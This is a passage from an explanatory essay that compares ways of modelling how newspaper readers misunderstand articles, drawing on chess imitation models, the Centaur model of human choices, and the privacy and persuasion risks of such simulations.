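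Modelling one person takes much more data. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting Maia to an individual player improves its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but requires at least 5,000 of that player's games. With about 1,000 games, the original model is often better. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) needs only about 20 games because it starts from models of similar players, but developers first need around 2,500 games from each of those players.

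*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that accuracy is the wrong measure because it ignores how much people's choices vary. This matters even more for reader models. If 15% of readers misread a headline, a model that always predicts "understood" is right 85% of the time but is useless to an editor, who needs to know about the 15%.

### Why news is harder than chess

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess because programs already played better than people, so the programs' skill didn't limit which players they could imitate. Chess also offered vast records of human decisions and the positions in which people made them. Finally, the players ranged from beginners to world champions, and each had a reliable rating.

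Today's language models may know enough about most news stories to meet the first condition, but news doesn't meet the other two. A newspaper's website records what people clicked on and how long they stayed, but not what they believed afterwards. The newspaper also has no rating of each reader's ability to understand the news.

A single rating might not be enough anyway. Maia-3 represents skill by mixing two sets of numbers that it learned in training, one for very weak play and one for very strong play:

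skill setting = γ × (weak) + (1 − γ) × (strong), where γ = (5000 − rating) / 5000

A player with a rating of 1500 is therefore 70% weak and 30% strong. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes this as moving along a single straight line. Readers of the vaccine story don't fit on one line, because which reader is stronger can depend on the sentence. A statistician may know nothing about antibodies, and a nurse may know a lot about vaccines but misread the 95%.

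A chess position also contains nearly everything a player needs to choose a move, and there are usually a few dozen legal moves at most. Readers need knowledge from outside a headline to understand it, and there is no fixed list of ways to misread it. Public knowledge also changes, while the rules of chess stay the same. Many more people had heard of vaccine efficacy in 2021 than in 2019, so a reader model from 2019 would soon have been out of date.

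### Centaur and general models of behaviour

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, the best-known attempt at a general model. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, written out in ordinary language. The data contain over 10 million choices, according to *The AI interviewer*. In typical experiments, people repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards or try to remember an earlier item in a sequence. Centaur predicted people's choices better than both the original Llama and psychologists' specialised models, including on some tasks that weren't in its training data.

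Predicting a choice is easier than simulating a person. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two options, one of which pays out more often, and the payout rates swap partway through. A model predicting someone's tenth choice can use their first nine, but a model simulating a person has to produce all ten itself, so an early error can affect the rest. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicts well, but that its simulated behaviour differs systematically from real people's. A newspaper that wants to test a headline before publication needs a simulation, because no reader has responded to it yet.

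*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that Centaur models behaviour but not the thinking behind it. Centaur would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that didn't come from people, so a good fit doesn't show that it models how people think. This may not matter if an editor only wants to know how many readers will answer 500, but to fix the article she needs to know why they give that answer.

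Centaur's training data also raise doubts about how general it is. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) lists the types of experiment in the data as decision-making, memory, learning from labelled examples, two kinds of sequential choice task, and a miscellaneous group. None of the named types is reading comprehension. The paper also questions how far Centaur's results reflect human thinking rather than patterns specific to this collection of experiments.

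Some evidence suggests that Centaur's training carries over to comprehension. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine earlier studies of how programmers understand code. In several, people had to work out the output of short pieces of code, some of which contained constructions known to confuse programmers. Centaur's predictions were closer to people's answers than the original Llama's, although Centaur's training had involved much simpler tasks.

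Lehmen and colleagues then removed parts of the input to find out where the improvement came from. Centaur depended less than Llama on a participant's earlier answers, and benefited more from information about the task. This makes it less likely that Centaur was only copying habits such as favouring one end of a rating scale. But more than half of the recorded trials came from a study in which people rated how readable code was, and such ratings measure how well people feel they understand the code. The comparison was also with a single language model from 2024, so it doesn't show that Centaur would beat a current one.

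*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes work to extend Centaur's training data to more kinds of experiment and to add details about each participant. It also argues that any such simulator needs continual checks against human data it hasn't trained on. Details about participants may well improve predictions, but they would also make the model more useful for targeting particular people.

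### Four designs for the vaccine article

The newspaper could choose between four designs for its reader model. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Design | Accuracy | Data needed | Transfer to new subjects | What it reveals about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow model per subject | Potentially good on ideas it covers | Many readers' answers in every subject | Poor | Common misreadings in that subject |
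| One general model of people | Promising in experiments, unproven for news | Very large and varied records | Potentially the best | Possibly attitudes and choices as well |
| General language model with a human limit | Good on some averages, weak on which questions people fail | Little to build, more to calibrate | Broad knowledge, but the limit may not carry over | Whatever the language model can predict |
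| Constant testing of readers | Poor at first, good after several answers | No earlier records, but many good questions | Good, if the system can write the questions | The answers of everyone it tests |

A narrow model of medical news could learn that many adults answer 500 to the question about the town. Suppose the newspaper needs 200 questions to cover medical news, and 100 readers answer each one, giving 20,000 answers. With 100 answers to a question, the newspaper could measure a misreading rate of 15% to within about 7 percentage points. Covering 50 subjects this way would take a million answers, and the sentence about the freezer might still fall outside all of those subjects.

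The newspaper could use fewer models by dividing them by type of misreading instead of by subject. A claim that an alarm "cuts burglaries by 95%" isn't about medicine, but readers are likely to make the same mistake with it as with the vaccine headline. One model of how people misread relative percentages could cover both.

A narrow model can be misused only within its subject, but if it keeps records of individuals, it may identify them. Monroe and colleagues cite work that reliably recognised chess players from just a few games.

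A general model like Centaur could use what people misunderstand about burglar alarms to predict what they will misunderstand about vaccines. How well this works depends on whether misunderstandings in different subjects have common causes. Developers could check by training a model on people's answers about medicine and finance, then testing it on law. If it did no better than a model trained on a few hundred answers about law alone, a general model would offer little benefit.

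The general model would also be the most dangerous if misused. *The AI interviewer* describes how researchers interviewed over 1,000 people and built a simulation of each one. The simulations reproduced the participants' survey answers nearly as reliably as the participants did two weeks later. Survey answers are mostly about attitudes, not comprehension, but a campaign could use such simulations to find the message most likely to sway each person.

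The third design takes a capable language model and limits it, for example by restricting its memory to four facts or instructing it to treat the 95% as a share of all vaccinated people. In Balog and Bakken's study, the memory limit brought one model's average close to that of real pupils, but the model still failed different questions than the pupils did. The model already has information about freezers and placebos, so it can generate a much wider range of possible misunderstandings than a narrow model. But each limit is a developer's guess about what readers lack until someone checks it against real answers.

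An experiment on Maia-2 shows how such a limit can work inside a model. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected positions in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest skill setting but found the best move at higher ones. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the skill setting. So when Maia-2 plays like a beginner, it still has the information about the threat but doesn't act on it.

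The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this internal activity into a move. At skill settings below 1200, the share of positions where Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 could already solve these positions at higher settings, so the figure doesn't describe its play in general.

This suggests that a model can imitate someone's mistakes while keeping knowledge that person lacks. But Maia-2 learned when to make mistakes from records of real games, and a prompt such as "answer as an adult who hasn't studied statistics" contains no such records. The experiment also shows that a limit on behaviour may be easy to remove. If a newspaper restricts its model to predicting comprehension, the model keeps its ability to predict what persuades people.

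The fourth design stores very little about readers in advance and asks questions to find out what they know. Suppose the vaccine article relies on 20 ideas, and the system starts with a 40% probability that the reader knows each one. With the slip and guess rates from the earlier example, and ignoring any learning, two correct answers about an idea raise it to 93%. Even a reader who knows all 20 ideas would have to answer 40 questions. At 30 seconds each, that would take 20 minutes, which might be acceptable in a course but not in a newspaper.

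To write a useful question, the system also needs some idea of what people might get wrong. Someone would think to ask about freezers only if they suspected that readers don't know how cold freezers get. The system starts with no information about its readers, but the answers it collects can become a detailed record of each reader unless developers delete them.

### Combining a broad model with narrow measurements

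These designs can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If a general language model correctly predicts that almost every adult knows 17 of the 20 ideas, the system only has to test the other three, which takes six questions and three minutes. The language model doesn't need precise estimates for this, because it only has to separate what nearly everyone knows from what many people might not.

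Suggesting possible misunderstandings therefore takes broad knowledge, but measuring how common they are can be done with narrow data. A newspaper could have a language model list possible misreadings of the vaccine article, then test for the most serious ones with 200 readers before publication. If the rate of a misreading were 15%, this test would estimate it to within about 5 percentage points. Asking some of the readers to explain the headline in their own words could also reveal misreadings that the language model missed.

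The newspaper could delete the individual answers and keep only the totals for each question. The totals could not be used to identify or target a particular reader, but they would still show which omissions most people miss. The language model that made the list would be as general as before, so the newspaper would still need to keep it from choosing which facts the article includes.
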